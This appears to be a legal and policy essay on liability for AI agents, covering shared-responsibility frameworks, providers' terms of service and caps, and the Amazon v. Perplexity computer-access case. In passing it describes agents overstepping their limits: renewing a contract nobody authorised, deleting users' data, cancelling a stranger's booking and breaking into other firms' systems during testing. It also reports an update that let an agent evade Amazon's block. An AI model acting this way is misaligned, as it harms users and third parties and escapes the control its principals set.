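Anthropic treats protection against prompt injection as a responsibility it shares with the user. It trains its models to recognise these attacks, monitors traffic to block them and has outside testers look for weaknesses. It warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection and leaves the user to judge a command before approving it.

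*We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard by an author at a security company, alleges that AI vendors "almost universally" rejected reports from the company's researchers, calling problems such as prompt injection and user error "out of scope". It doesn't name the vendors, so the claim is hard to check. Microsoft says publicly that its customers are accountable for reducing the risk of prompt injection when they use AI services. CoSAI divides that job among four parties. The model provider is responsible for how susceptible the model is, the platform provider for containing the damage, the application developer for building the guardrails, and the organisation using the system for deciding what data it can reach. CoSAI's division better matches what each party controls, because customers can restrict an agent's access but can't retrain somebody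 else's model.

These classifications affect which problems get fixed and whether the person who reports them is paid, but they don't bind a court. If a vendor has called a dangerous behaviour "intended", that could even help an injured person show that the vendor knew about it.

### Where the cloud comparison breaks down

Unlike a rented server, which runs the instructions it receives, an agent chooses its own next step. Deep Root could have prevented its leak by checking a setting, but an agent's user can choose sensible settings and still lose data because the model made a bad choice that those settings allowed.

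OpenAI gives an example in which no individual control fails. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The business may have approved the vendor and the amount, but it never authorised the agent to enter a new contract. A table of who owns each control would not show whose mistake this was. The provider supplied the model's judgement and the customer supplied the goal and the access, so the error belongs partly to security "of" the service and partly to security "in" it.

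SiliconANGLE argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layers of infrastructure, but agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. It therefore calls for shared accountability for decisions and outcomes as well as for security tasks. Organizations disagree on how to share it. CoSAI moves accountability towards developers and platforms as agents become more autonomous, while OpenAI leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deployed the agent.

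Even an agreed table of responsibilities would not determine compensation. CoSAI says its framework leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy. It cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy. The customer could recover the money without working out which layer of the chatbot had failed.

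### When a table matters in law

A responsibility table can have legal force if the parties make it part of their contract. CoSAI recommends adding such tables to contracts with suppliers and, for the most autonomous agents, requiring clauses that cover the outcomes of the agents' decisions. If a supplier then neglects a task the contract gives it, the customer may have a claim for breach. Large businesses can negotiate such clauses, but someone who installs a coding agent usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

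A responsibility table that isn't part of the contract can still be evidence of what reasonable care required. CoSAI expects organisations running highly autonomous agents to test their emergency stop monthly or after each deployment, and OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task. A business that did neither would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known of these precautions. The same guidance could be used as evidence against a provider that ignored its own advice. But these frameworks are voluntary and new, so whether a company followed one doesn't settle whether it took reasonable care. A table agreed between a provider and its customer also can't take away the claims of a third party who never accepted it.

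## What do terms of service and licences leave the user to bear?

The contract between a user and a provider often settles who pays for harm, which a responsibility table rarely does. The current terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the user responsible for what an agent does, and they cap most claims at roughly what the user paid for the service. Both rules apply whether the agent runs on the provider's servers or on a laptop. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of an EU consumer and found new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights. People must accept such terms to use the services, but earlier research suggests that they don't understand the terms well.

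### Which contract applies

Individual ChatGPT users in the United States accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, and its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November. Claude subscribers accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025. The same terms apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when someone uses it through a personal plan. They also cover associated apps and software, which would include Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Google's current general terms (2026) took effect on 30 July, and Google adds a few extra terms for Antigravity.

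Businesses get different documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI published a version of its *Services Agreement* for businesses in May 2025 and replaced it with one dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas found the newer version still in place on 21 October, with the same cap on damages and the same exclusion of indirect losses.

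People who don't run a business can still be bound by business terms. Anthropic's commercial terms govern every API key, the credential that lets other software use its models, so a hobbyist who uses one to connect OpenClaw to Claude accepts a contract that Anthropic describes as not for consumer use. Connecting OpenClaw through a personal subscription instead could breach the consumer terms, which forbid automated access except through an API key or with Anthropic's explicit permission.

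When the harness and the model come from different companies, the user may have no contract with the model's maker. A company that uses Cursor with its default set-up buys from Cursor, which buys from Anthropic. Anthropic's liability cap then doesn't bind the company, but the company also has no contract under which to claim against Anthropic.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also promises that directing Claude to act will not break any law. The terms warn that actions may contain errors or differ from what the user intended. Under these terms, the user is therefore responsible for the result even when the agent misunderstands an instruction.

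OpenAI's rules for agents are newer and more detailed. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added terms for "dots", its autonomous agents, on 30 September 2026. The user decides what access and authority to give a dot, must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences, and is responsible for its actions and for what it shares. Someone who gave an agent a task and went to sleep would have trouble showing that they had supervised it adequately. The user is also responsible for purchases and must watch the account and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. Payment law determines whether the bank must then refund the money.

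Google's terms have the strongest wording. They make Antigravity users "solely responsible" for the agent's actions, for the access they give it and for supervising it when they use it on live systems. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for businesses contain almost the same clause.

These clauses divide responsibility between the user and the provider, and they make it harder for the user to pass the cost of harm back to the provider. They don't make the user liable to everyone the agent harms, because a stranger still needs their own legal claim to get compensation.

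### Warranties and excluded losses

A warranty is a promise about how a product will perform. All three companies supply their consumer services "as is", which means they make no such promise beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's business terms do the same. In its May 2025 business agreement, however, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If that documentation said that an agent's sandbox confined changes to one folder, and the agent deleted files elsewhere because the sandbox failed, a business could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. A consumer with the same problem would have no such promise in the terms to rely on.

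The contracts also exclude some kinds of loss, however small the amount. Lawyers distinguish between direct losses, which follow naturally from a breach, and indirect or consequential losses, which depend on the customer's circumstances. If a firm's database disappears, the cost of rebuilding it is arguably direct, while the sales lost in the meantime are more likely to be consequential. OpenAI's consumer terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, "including" damages for loss of data. Anthropic's commercial terms have similar wording.

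The word "including" leaves room for a dispute. A provider would read the clause as excluding liability for all data losses, and a user would reply that it excludes only indirect ones. Courts often resolve ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that drafted it. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by stating in its commercial terms that neither party counts as the drafter.

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude both direct and indirect damages, so the distinction doesn't matter there. Taken literally, this leaves nothing for the cap on damages to limit, but the cap would matter if a court refused to enforce the exclusion. Google excludes lost profits and indirect losses but doesn't list lost data. It accepts liability only for breaching its own terms, and because those terms make no promises about reliability, a user harmed by an unreliable agent would find it hard to prove a breach.

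### Who must cover whom

An indemnity is a promise to pay if someone else makes a claim against the other party. Individuals owe one to Anthropic but not to OpenAI or Google, which require indemnities only from businesses and organisations. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims and legal fees related to the subscriber's use of the service or its actions, whether or not the subscriber broke the terms. If a subscriber's agent cancelled a stranger's booking and the stranger sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the subscriber to pay for its defence. The subscriber could contest that demand if the model itself was at fault, because California law governs the contract and courts there are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own active negligence.

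In business agreements, the provider and the customer indemnify each other, but against different risks. Anthropic and OpenAI protect business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. Neither promises to protect a customer whose agent damages somebody else's system. The customer protects Anthropic against claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that violates Anthropic's policies. Customers protect OpenAI against claims related to their content, their own applications or use that breaks the agreement. An agent's task is an input and its commands are arguably outputs, so a provider could argue that many accidents fall into these categories.

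The caps on damages don't apply to these indemnities. A business that has paid Anthropic $12,000 can recover at most that amount for its own destroyed data, but it could owe Anthropic far more if a third party's claim falls within the indemnity. Anthropic and OpenAI carry the same uncapped risk for intellectual property claims, which AI companies already faced before agents added a new danger.

### Does it matter where the agent acted?

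None of these contracts makes the user's claim stronger or weaker depending on whether an action took place on a server or a laptop. OpenAI's service terms come closest to mentioning the difference, in a section on software that customers install on "local machines", private cloud systems or other equipment they manage. That section treats the software as part of OpenAI's services, with the same disclaimers and limits on liability. Anthropic's definition of actions doesn't mention location.

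Google's clauses similarly make the customer solely responsible for the agent's actions, whether the product is software that people install (Antigravity) or a service that Google hosts (Gemini Enterprise).

Location can still have an indirect effect, because someone who installs an agent, unlike someone who uses a hosted one, receives a copy of the harness, which may have an open-source licence. Where that licence conflicts with Anthropic's consumer terms, the licence prevails for that part of the software. OpenAI likewise lets an open-source licence override its terms where the licence gives customers more rights. This helps people who want to modify the code, but it does little for someone who has lost data. For example, OpenAI publishes the command-line version of Codex under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has its own "as is" clause and exclusion of damages.

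Whether a service is in beta can matter more than where the agent runs. Anthropic's self-hosted environments for Claude Code, for example, are still in beta. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to the lesser of $1,000 and the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement excludes all liability for beta services. A business that moves an agent onto its own machines through a beta feature could therefore lose most of an already limited claim, because of the feature's beta status rather than the agent's location.

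### An agent destroys data worth $50,000

Suppose an agent deletes data that would cost $50,000 to rebuild, and no backup exists. The user can prove that the provider was at fault, and no court has set aside any of the contract. We can compare three users: a consumer who has paid $20 a month for at least a year, a business that has paid $1,000 a month, and someone who runs OpenClaw, which is free.

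OpenAI caps a consumer's claim at $100 or 12 months' fees for the service involved, whichever is greater. Anthropic has the same $100 minimum but counts only six months' fees, while Google counts 12 months' fees with a $200 minimum. For a user paying $20 a month, the cap is $240 with OpenAI or Google and $120 with Anthropic. For a user on a free plan, it is $100 with OpenAI or Anthropic and $200 with Google.

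Anthropic and OpenAI both cap damages at the fees the business paid in the previous 12 months, which were $12,000. ConductAtlas reports the same formula in Google Cloud's business terms. The business would bear at least $38,000 of its $50,000 loss. The cap would cover the whole loss only if the business had paid at least $50,000 in the past year. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a minimum for the cap, so a business that had an accident in its first week could recover almost nothing.

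OpenClaw is supplied under the MIT licence, a short and widely used open-source licence. It provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages, in contract, tort or otherwise, so there is no cap to calculate. It contains no indemnity and no clause about who is responsible for an agent's actions. An owner who also runs the model locally can recover nothing under these terms and may have no one to sue. If the owner instead pays Anthropic $50 a month for a remote model through an API key, that second contract would cap Anthropic's liability at $600.

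| User and agreement | Cap formula | Cap in the example | Main obstacle to recovering even that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, OpenAI | Greater of 12 months' fees and $100 | $240 | Exclusion of lost data |
| Consumer, Anthropic | Greater of 6 months' fees and $100 | $120 | Exclusion of direct damages |
| Consumer, Google | Greater of 12 months' fees and $200 | $240 | Google must have breached its own terms |
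| Business, OpenAI | 12 months' fees | $12,000 | Exclusion of indirect losses |
| Business, Anthropic | 12 months' fees | $12,000 | Exclusion of lost data |
| OpenClaw with a local model | No liability accepted | $0 | Total exclusion |
| OpenClaw with an Anthropic API key | 12 months' fees | $600 | Exclusion of lost data; fault may lie in the harness |

The figures in the table are caps, and each user could easily recover nothing. The caps in OpenAI's business agreement and Google's general terms don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a user who could prove either might recover the full $50,000.

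Few people would go to court over $240. OpenAI requires arbitration by a private arbitrator and bars class actions, although consumers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Individuals can also use a small claims court, probably the only route that makes sense for such a sum. Under Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms, disputes go to ordinary courts in California.

A cap based on fees would have given Jason Lemkin about as much as the refund that Replit promised him out of goodwill.

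Anthropic calls its consumer limits essential and says it would not offer the service on these terms without them. A reasonable argument for the limits is that a company charging $20 a month can't see how valuable each subscriber's files are, and the subscriber can usually back them up for less than the provider would charge to insure them. But a cap based on fees doesn't depend on how much damage an agent can do or how carefully the provider built it. The same mistake by the same model costs Anthropic up to 100 times more when it affects the business in the example than when it affects the subscriber.

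### Where the law overrides the contract

The liability caps bind only those who agreed to them, so a stranger whose computer an agent damages can sue the provider for the full loss if tort or product liability law gives them a claim. The rental companies in the PocketOS case were in this position with Cursor and Anthropic. Strangers also can't benefit from the contract, and Google states that its terms create no rights for other people. OpenAI and Anthropic make an exception for their own suppliers, who can rely on the limits on liability. A cloud company that provides servers for Anthropic's hosted agents therefore probably has the same protection against claims by the user as Anthropic.

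The cap can still affect a stranger's case indirectly. If the stranger sues the user and wins, the user can recover from the provider only up to the cap. The user may have to pay the rest, and a private individual may not have the money.

Some of the provider's liability to the user survives whatever the contract contains. California law governs all three companies' US consumer terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also rules out caps on damages for wilful injury, though companies may still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract. In 2007, the same court refused to enforce a parent's release of a city summer camp from liability for gross negligence, which it described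 as an extreme departure from ordinary care.

One bad choice by an agent is unlikely to meet that standard, but a provider might meet it if it knew its agent was wiping users' drives and didn't fix the fault for months. Californian courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which broadly means one that is very one-sided and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. Anthropic's exclusion of direct damages, combined with an indemnity from individual subscribers, could plausibly be challenged on this ground. But US courts regularly enforce liability caps in software contracts, so a consumer can't count on the challenge succeeding.

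European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly. National courts decide individual cases, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that they can't rewrite an unfair term, so a court that found a $240 cap unfair would remove it rather than raise it. The consumer in the example could then claim the whole $50,000 under national law, but would still have to prove that the provider was responsible and what the data was worth.

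The companies seem to have adapted to this. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* replace the US terms for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to ConductAtlas, the cap of $100 or 12 months' fees appears there in an addendum for business users, so it would not apply to consumers. Under one version of Anthropic's consumer terms, the user's contract is with Anthropic's Irish company.

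The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive also gives consumers remedies when a digital service doesn't match the contract or what they could reasonably expect. They can ask the supplier to fix the problem, seek a price reduction or end the contract. Suppliers can't contract out of these duties, but the directive leaves damages to national law and largely excludes free open-source software. Separately, EU product liability law forbids makers to exclude their liability by contract.

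These protections depend on whether the user is a consumer. Under EU law, only a person acting outside their trade or profession is a consumer, so a freelance developer whose agent deletes a client's project would normally not qualify. Labelling a contract "not for consumer use" doesn't settle the matter, so a hobbyist with an API key could argue that they were a consumer despite Anthropic's commercial terms.

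### What large customers get

Large companies can negotiate, but they rarely publish the results. One public example is the version of OpenAI's business agreement approved on 30 April 2026 by the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and replaces arbitration with the government's normal procedure for contract disputes. The liability cap no longer applies to fraud or to injury or death caused by negligence.

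For lost data, however, the government is in much the same position as any other business. OpenAI's liability is still capped at 12 months' fees, except in cases of gross negligence, and it accepts no liability for beta services. An agency that had paid $12,000 in fees over that period and lost data worth $50,000 would also have to bear $38,000 of the loss itself.

Federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting open-ended obligations to pay, so the removal of the indemnity may not reflect bargaining power either. Anthropic has also adapted its commercial terms for government customers, for instance by limiting some of their duties to compliance with federal law. Private companies may have obtained higher caps or a promise to cover damage by agents, but we can't tell from one government contract how common that is.

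### The terms of the websites an agent visits

When an agent books a table or searches a website, that website's terms may also apply to the user. Google forbids automated access to its content where machine-readable instructions on the page disallow it. OpenAI forbids automated extraction of data from its services. Anthropic bans automated access to its consumer services, so a Claude subscriber who lets another company's browser agent operate Claude.ai could breach that ban.

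The account holder, rather than the company that made the agent, has usually agreed to these terms. A user who tells an agent to work through their Google account is still bound by Google's rules, even if they didn't know which pages the agent would open. Anthropic makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and OpenAI has a similar rule.

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Google can suspend or close an account after a material or repeated breach of its terms, which for many people would also affect their email, photos and documents. Google normally gives notice first, but it can skip this to protect its systems or other users. A business must also indemnify Google if its breach leads a third party to bring legal proceedings. Anthropic's subscribers agree in advance that breaching its usage rules would cause irreparable harm, a term meant to make it easier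 for Anthropic to get a court order to stop the breach.

The agent's provider has usually protected itself against these consequences. OpenAI offers apps that let ChatGPT act on other companies' services, but it makes users solely responsible for what they do through them, and gives a restaurant reservation as an example. It also tells users not to enable an app until they have read the other service's terms. Few people are likely to read those terms before asking an agent to book a table, and an agent that chooses which websites to visit may use some whose terms the user had no chance to read.

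Whether those terms bind such a user depends on how the website presents them. US courts are more willing to enforce terms that a visitor actively accepted than terms behind a link at the bottom of a page. An agent that clicks "I agree" complicates this, because the person may never have seen the page. A local agent working in the user's own logged-in browser leaves little doubt about whose account it used. When a hosted agent visits a public page from the provider's servers, the website may have only the provider's IP address, and might pursue the provider first.

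## If an agent enters another company's system, who has acted?

A website's terms bind only the people who accepted them, but computer-access law applies to anyone who enters a system without permission, and breaking it can be a crime. When an agent enters a system at a user's request, following instructions from a model that the provider runs, a court has to decide whether the user or the provider entered it. *Amazon v. Perplexity* was the first case in which a US federal appeals court faced that question, and the answer depended on where the agent ran.

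### Access and authorisation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies that have lost enough money can sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company bringing the kind of claim Amazon brought must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected".

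Most disputes under the Act have been about authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because his department's policy restricted his reasons for searching the database, not his access to it. The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can count as gates.

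Before AI agents, there was rarely any dispute about who had accessed a system. A person who logs in with a stolen password has clearly entered it, and so has a company whose own program copies a website. When a user gives an agent a task, the provider's model determines each click, so it is less clear whether the user or the provider has entered the system.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is Perplexity's AI browser, and its optional agent is called the Assistant. It is a local agent with a remote model. Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks it to buy batteries:

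1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The model there picks the next step, such as a search or a click, and sends an instruction back.
4. The browser carries out the instruction, which sends a new request from the user's computer to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the agent finishes. Amazon receives requests only from the user's browser, in the user's account. Perplexity has said that it never stores users' credentials on its servers, as Sriram and Nair (2025) reported when the dispute became public.

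An earlier Perplexity product seems to have worked differently. Amazon alleges that in November 2024 a tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to the trade publication Retail Insight Network. If so, it would be much harder to say that the shopper entered Amazon's system.

### The injunction

Amazon says it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got round it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Comet also identified itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon could not easily tell the agent from a person shopping. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis, points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because many sites work badly with browsers they don't recognise.

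Amazon sent Perplexity its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) on 31 October and sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the claimant is likely to win. She accepted that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission, but held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission, which Amazon had withdrawn. She also told Perplexity to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction about a week later, and according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026)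 the injunction never took effect.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They first found that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers". They then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access those servers.

Amazon had a good argument on that second point. Its lawyer said at the hearing that if you cut the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, the shopping stops, so the user could not be the only one accessing the store. The judges replied that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, and that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the software was "a tool, not a person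 for statutory purposes".

The point about tools rules out the software as the one who acted. But "whoever" includes companies as well as individuals, so the court still had to choose between Perplexity and the user. The court based its choice mainly on the path the data took.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could also make users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the risk that the Assistant would not pick the best product or price.

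The panel rejected the California claim for the same reason as the federal one. That part of the decision is less convincing, because the panel itself described the California law as defining access more broadly and covering a person "causing the access". Perplexity's instructions were arguably one cause of every request the browser sent.

Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the injunction ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the result. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) also stressed that it was narrow and thought Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

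### Amazon tries again

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers, and that Amazon is relying more on contract law than on hacking law. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's, it would undermine the factual basis of the August decision. That decision was only a forecast of who was likely to win on the evidence then available, so the district court can reach a different result on a fuller record.

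Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that anything users share goes into secure storage, where Muse can use it without seeing it. That doesn't settle who enters Amazon's store. If Muse visits the store from Meta's servers, it would be a better test of the law on hosted agents than Comet.

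### What the court left open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It decided the case on access, so it did not need to rule on authorisation or on whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here their servers) and tortious interference among the claims a website might still bring.

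The most important question the judges left open is whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". They also didn't explain how much control that would take.

Educated Guesswork gives an example that would probably qualify. An agentic browser carries out whatever instructions arrive from the vendor's servers, and nothing technical forces the vendor to base them on what the user asked for. The vendor could skip the model and send its own commands, using the browser to visit other sites with the user's credentials. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, but most engineers would say the vendor was visiting those sites. Educated Guesswork doesn't suggest that Perplexity does this.

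Perplexity's alleged update in August 2025 is a harder case. Amazon could argue that a company that reprograms every copy of its agent to get past a particular website's barrier has taken control of how the agent enters. Perplexity could reply that it only kept a tool working for people who wanted to shop. The panel knew about the dispute over blocking and still ruled for Perplexity, so Amazon's argument would probably need stronger evidence to succeed.

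### Would the provider of a hosted agent have accessed the site?

The decision dealt only with Comet, so applying it to other arrangements is inference. The first question in each case is whose computer contacts the website.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the website | Who probably "accessed" it, on the panel's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Local agent with a remote model | User's | User, as in the Comet ruling |
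| Fully local agent | User's | User |
| Self-hosted agent | Server the user rents | User, who controls the server |
| Hosted agent | Provider's | Perhaps the provider |

OpenAI described ChatGPT agent, which it announced in July 2025, as carrying out tasks "using its own virtual computer". If a user asks a hosted agent like this to buy batteries, a machine in the provider's data centre sends the request to the shop and receives the page. The panel's main finding about Perplexity, that it did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, would be untrue of this provider.

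The provider could still argue that the user chose the shop and the task, and that a virtual computer is as much a tool as a browser. Even if a court found that the provider had accessed the site, the site's owner would still have to prove the other elements of the claim, including lack of authorisation.

The strongest precedent for a website on authorisation is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, for a promotional campaign that caused messages to go out on Facebook. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the members and Facebook.

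The *Amazon* panel left that ruling in place. It explained that the earlier judges had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly analysed authorisation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the panel found Comet closer to *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. A hosted agent looks more like Power than like BrandTotal's extension. Its provider would be in the weakest position if it kept sending agents to a website whose operator had told it in writing to stay out.

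In June 2026, a German court treated the AI summaries that Google generates in response to people's searches as Google's own statements. The ruling contrasts with the Ninth Circuit's but doesn't conflict with it, because the German case was about what Google had stated and the American one was about entering a computer. The German ruling shows that a court can attribute a hosted system's output to the company that runs it, even if a user asked for that output. A provider could more easily argue that the ruling doesn't apply when an agent posts a comment from the user's own account, because readers would take the user to be the author.

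### When nobody meant to break in

In Amazon's case, the agent was doing what its user had asked. The Act covers only intentional access, so it is harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so the intention has to belong to a human.

Andrew Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list in Australia. If American law had applied, Bird could have said that he meant the agent to use the booking system but not to interfere with other people's bookings. The maker of the model could have said that it didn't know about the gym. It's quite possible that neither had the intention the Act requires, wherever the agent ran. The gym or its customer would then need another kind of claim, such as negligence.

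The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems has a similar limit. It requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. That duty wouldn't cover an accidental break-in.

The AI companies whose models broke into other firms' systems during testing could also deny that they intended the break-ins.

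### Does the route matter?

Educated Guesswork argues that where the model runs has little to do with who is responsible. Perplexity runs its model on its own servers for commercial reasons, but it could ship a smaller one inside the browser. The agent would then keep shopping even if its connection to Perplexity were cut, so Amazon's argument about cutting the connection would fail, though Amazon would presumably be just as unhappy. Perplexity could still change the model and its instructions through updates, so a company can keep a good deal of control over an agent that never contacts its servers during a task.

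Wu also thinks the request's route is the wrong test, partly because agents are moving from users' machines to providers' servers. He proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts should presume that the provider shares the user's authorisation, whichever computer sent the request. The website could defeat that presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes.

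His argument draws on the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, known as their principals. Under that law, an agent has authority to do what the principal asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Someone who lends a shopping service their password for one purchase hasn't agreed to let the service use the account for its own projects.

Wu finds support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini provided technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software, and it downloaded Oracle's support materials for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California law, because the customers were entitled to the materials and Rimini downloaded them on the customers' behalf. Because Rimini used its own tools to download them, the case is a better guide to hosted agents than Comet.

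Under Wu's test, the answer is the same whether a hosted agent or a local one buys the batteries for the user. That is an advantage over the panel's approach, where the same purchase could be lawful or a federal offence depending on which machine sent the request. Wu also points out that the user and the website might both be unaware of which machine sent it.

His test is hard for a website to apply, because the website never sees what the user asked for and so can't easily tell whether a visit served the user or the provider. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery is expensive, though, and many visits may serve both the user and the provider. Educated Guesswork raises the possibility that Perplexity trains its models on pages it retrieves for users. If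 it did, each purchase made for a user would also benefit Perplexity's business slightly.

The test also works better for disloyal agents than for incompetent ones. Wu would lift the presumption only for access that served the provider's ends. An agent that misunderstands its task and opens the wrong company's database isn't serving those ends, so the access would count as the user's, even if a fault in the model caused the mistake.

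### Recorders and ticket software

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his own comments to McCarthy's article, compares the case with two older disputes. In one, Cablevision, a cable company, let subscribers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. When film and television companies sued for copyright infringement, a federal appeals court held that the subscriber who pressed the button had made the copy. The ruling helps the provider of a hosted agent, because the court treated the customer as the one who acted even though the company owned and ran the machine. But an agent makes many choices between the request and the purchase, while Cablevision's machine copied the programme the subscriber selected.

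In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), by contrast, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though RMG's customers were the ones buying tickets. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets, and the brokers operated it. RMG also helped relay the brokers' requests through a range of internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

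Goldman suggests that courts could reconcile these cases by looking closely at what each provider does to help its users, and treating the provider as the one who acted once its help passes some threshold. But nobody knows where that threshold is. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

### What this leaves for users

If the user is the one who enters the website, its operator may be able to sue the user. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-access claims against Perplexity's customers. The panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

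A hacking claim against an ordinary shopper looks weak. The shopper has a valid Amazon account, and after *Van Buren* a person who is entitled to access a system does not become a hacker merely by doing so for a forbidden purpose. Wu argues that using forbidden software should be treated the same way. The answer could change if Amazon closed the account and the shopper's agent found another way in, because the shopper would no longer be entitled to access the system.

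A contract claim is more realistic. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not unauthorised access. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. But hiQ was a business collecting data in bulk, and a website is unlikely to seek that much from a person who bought batteries. Suing one software company is also cheaper than pursuing thousands of customers. Wu notes that nothing in the record showed Amazon closing any Comet user's account, although its terms allowed it to.

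### Designing around the ruling

Law firms quickly used the decision to advise AI companies. Wilson Sonsini told them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. Cooley warned that agents that don't connect through the user's computer will carry more risk.

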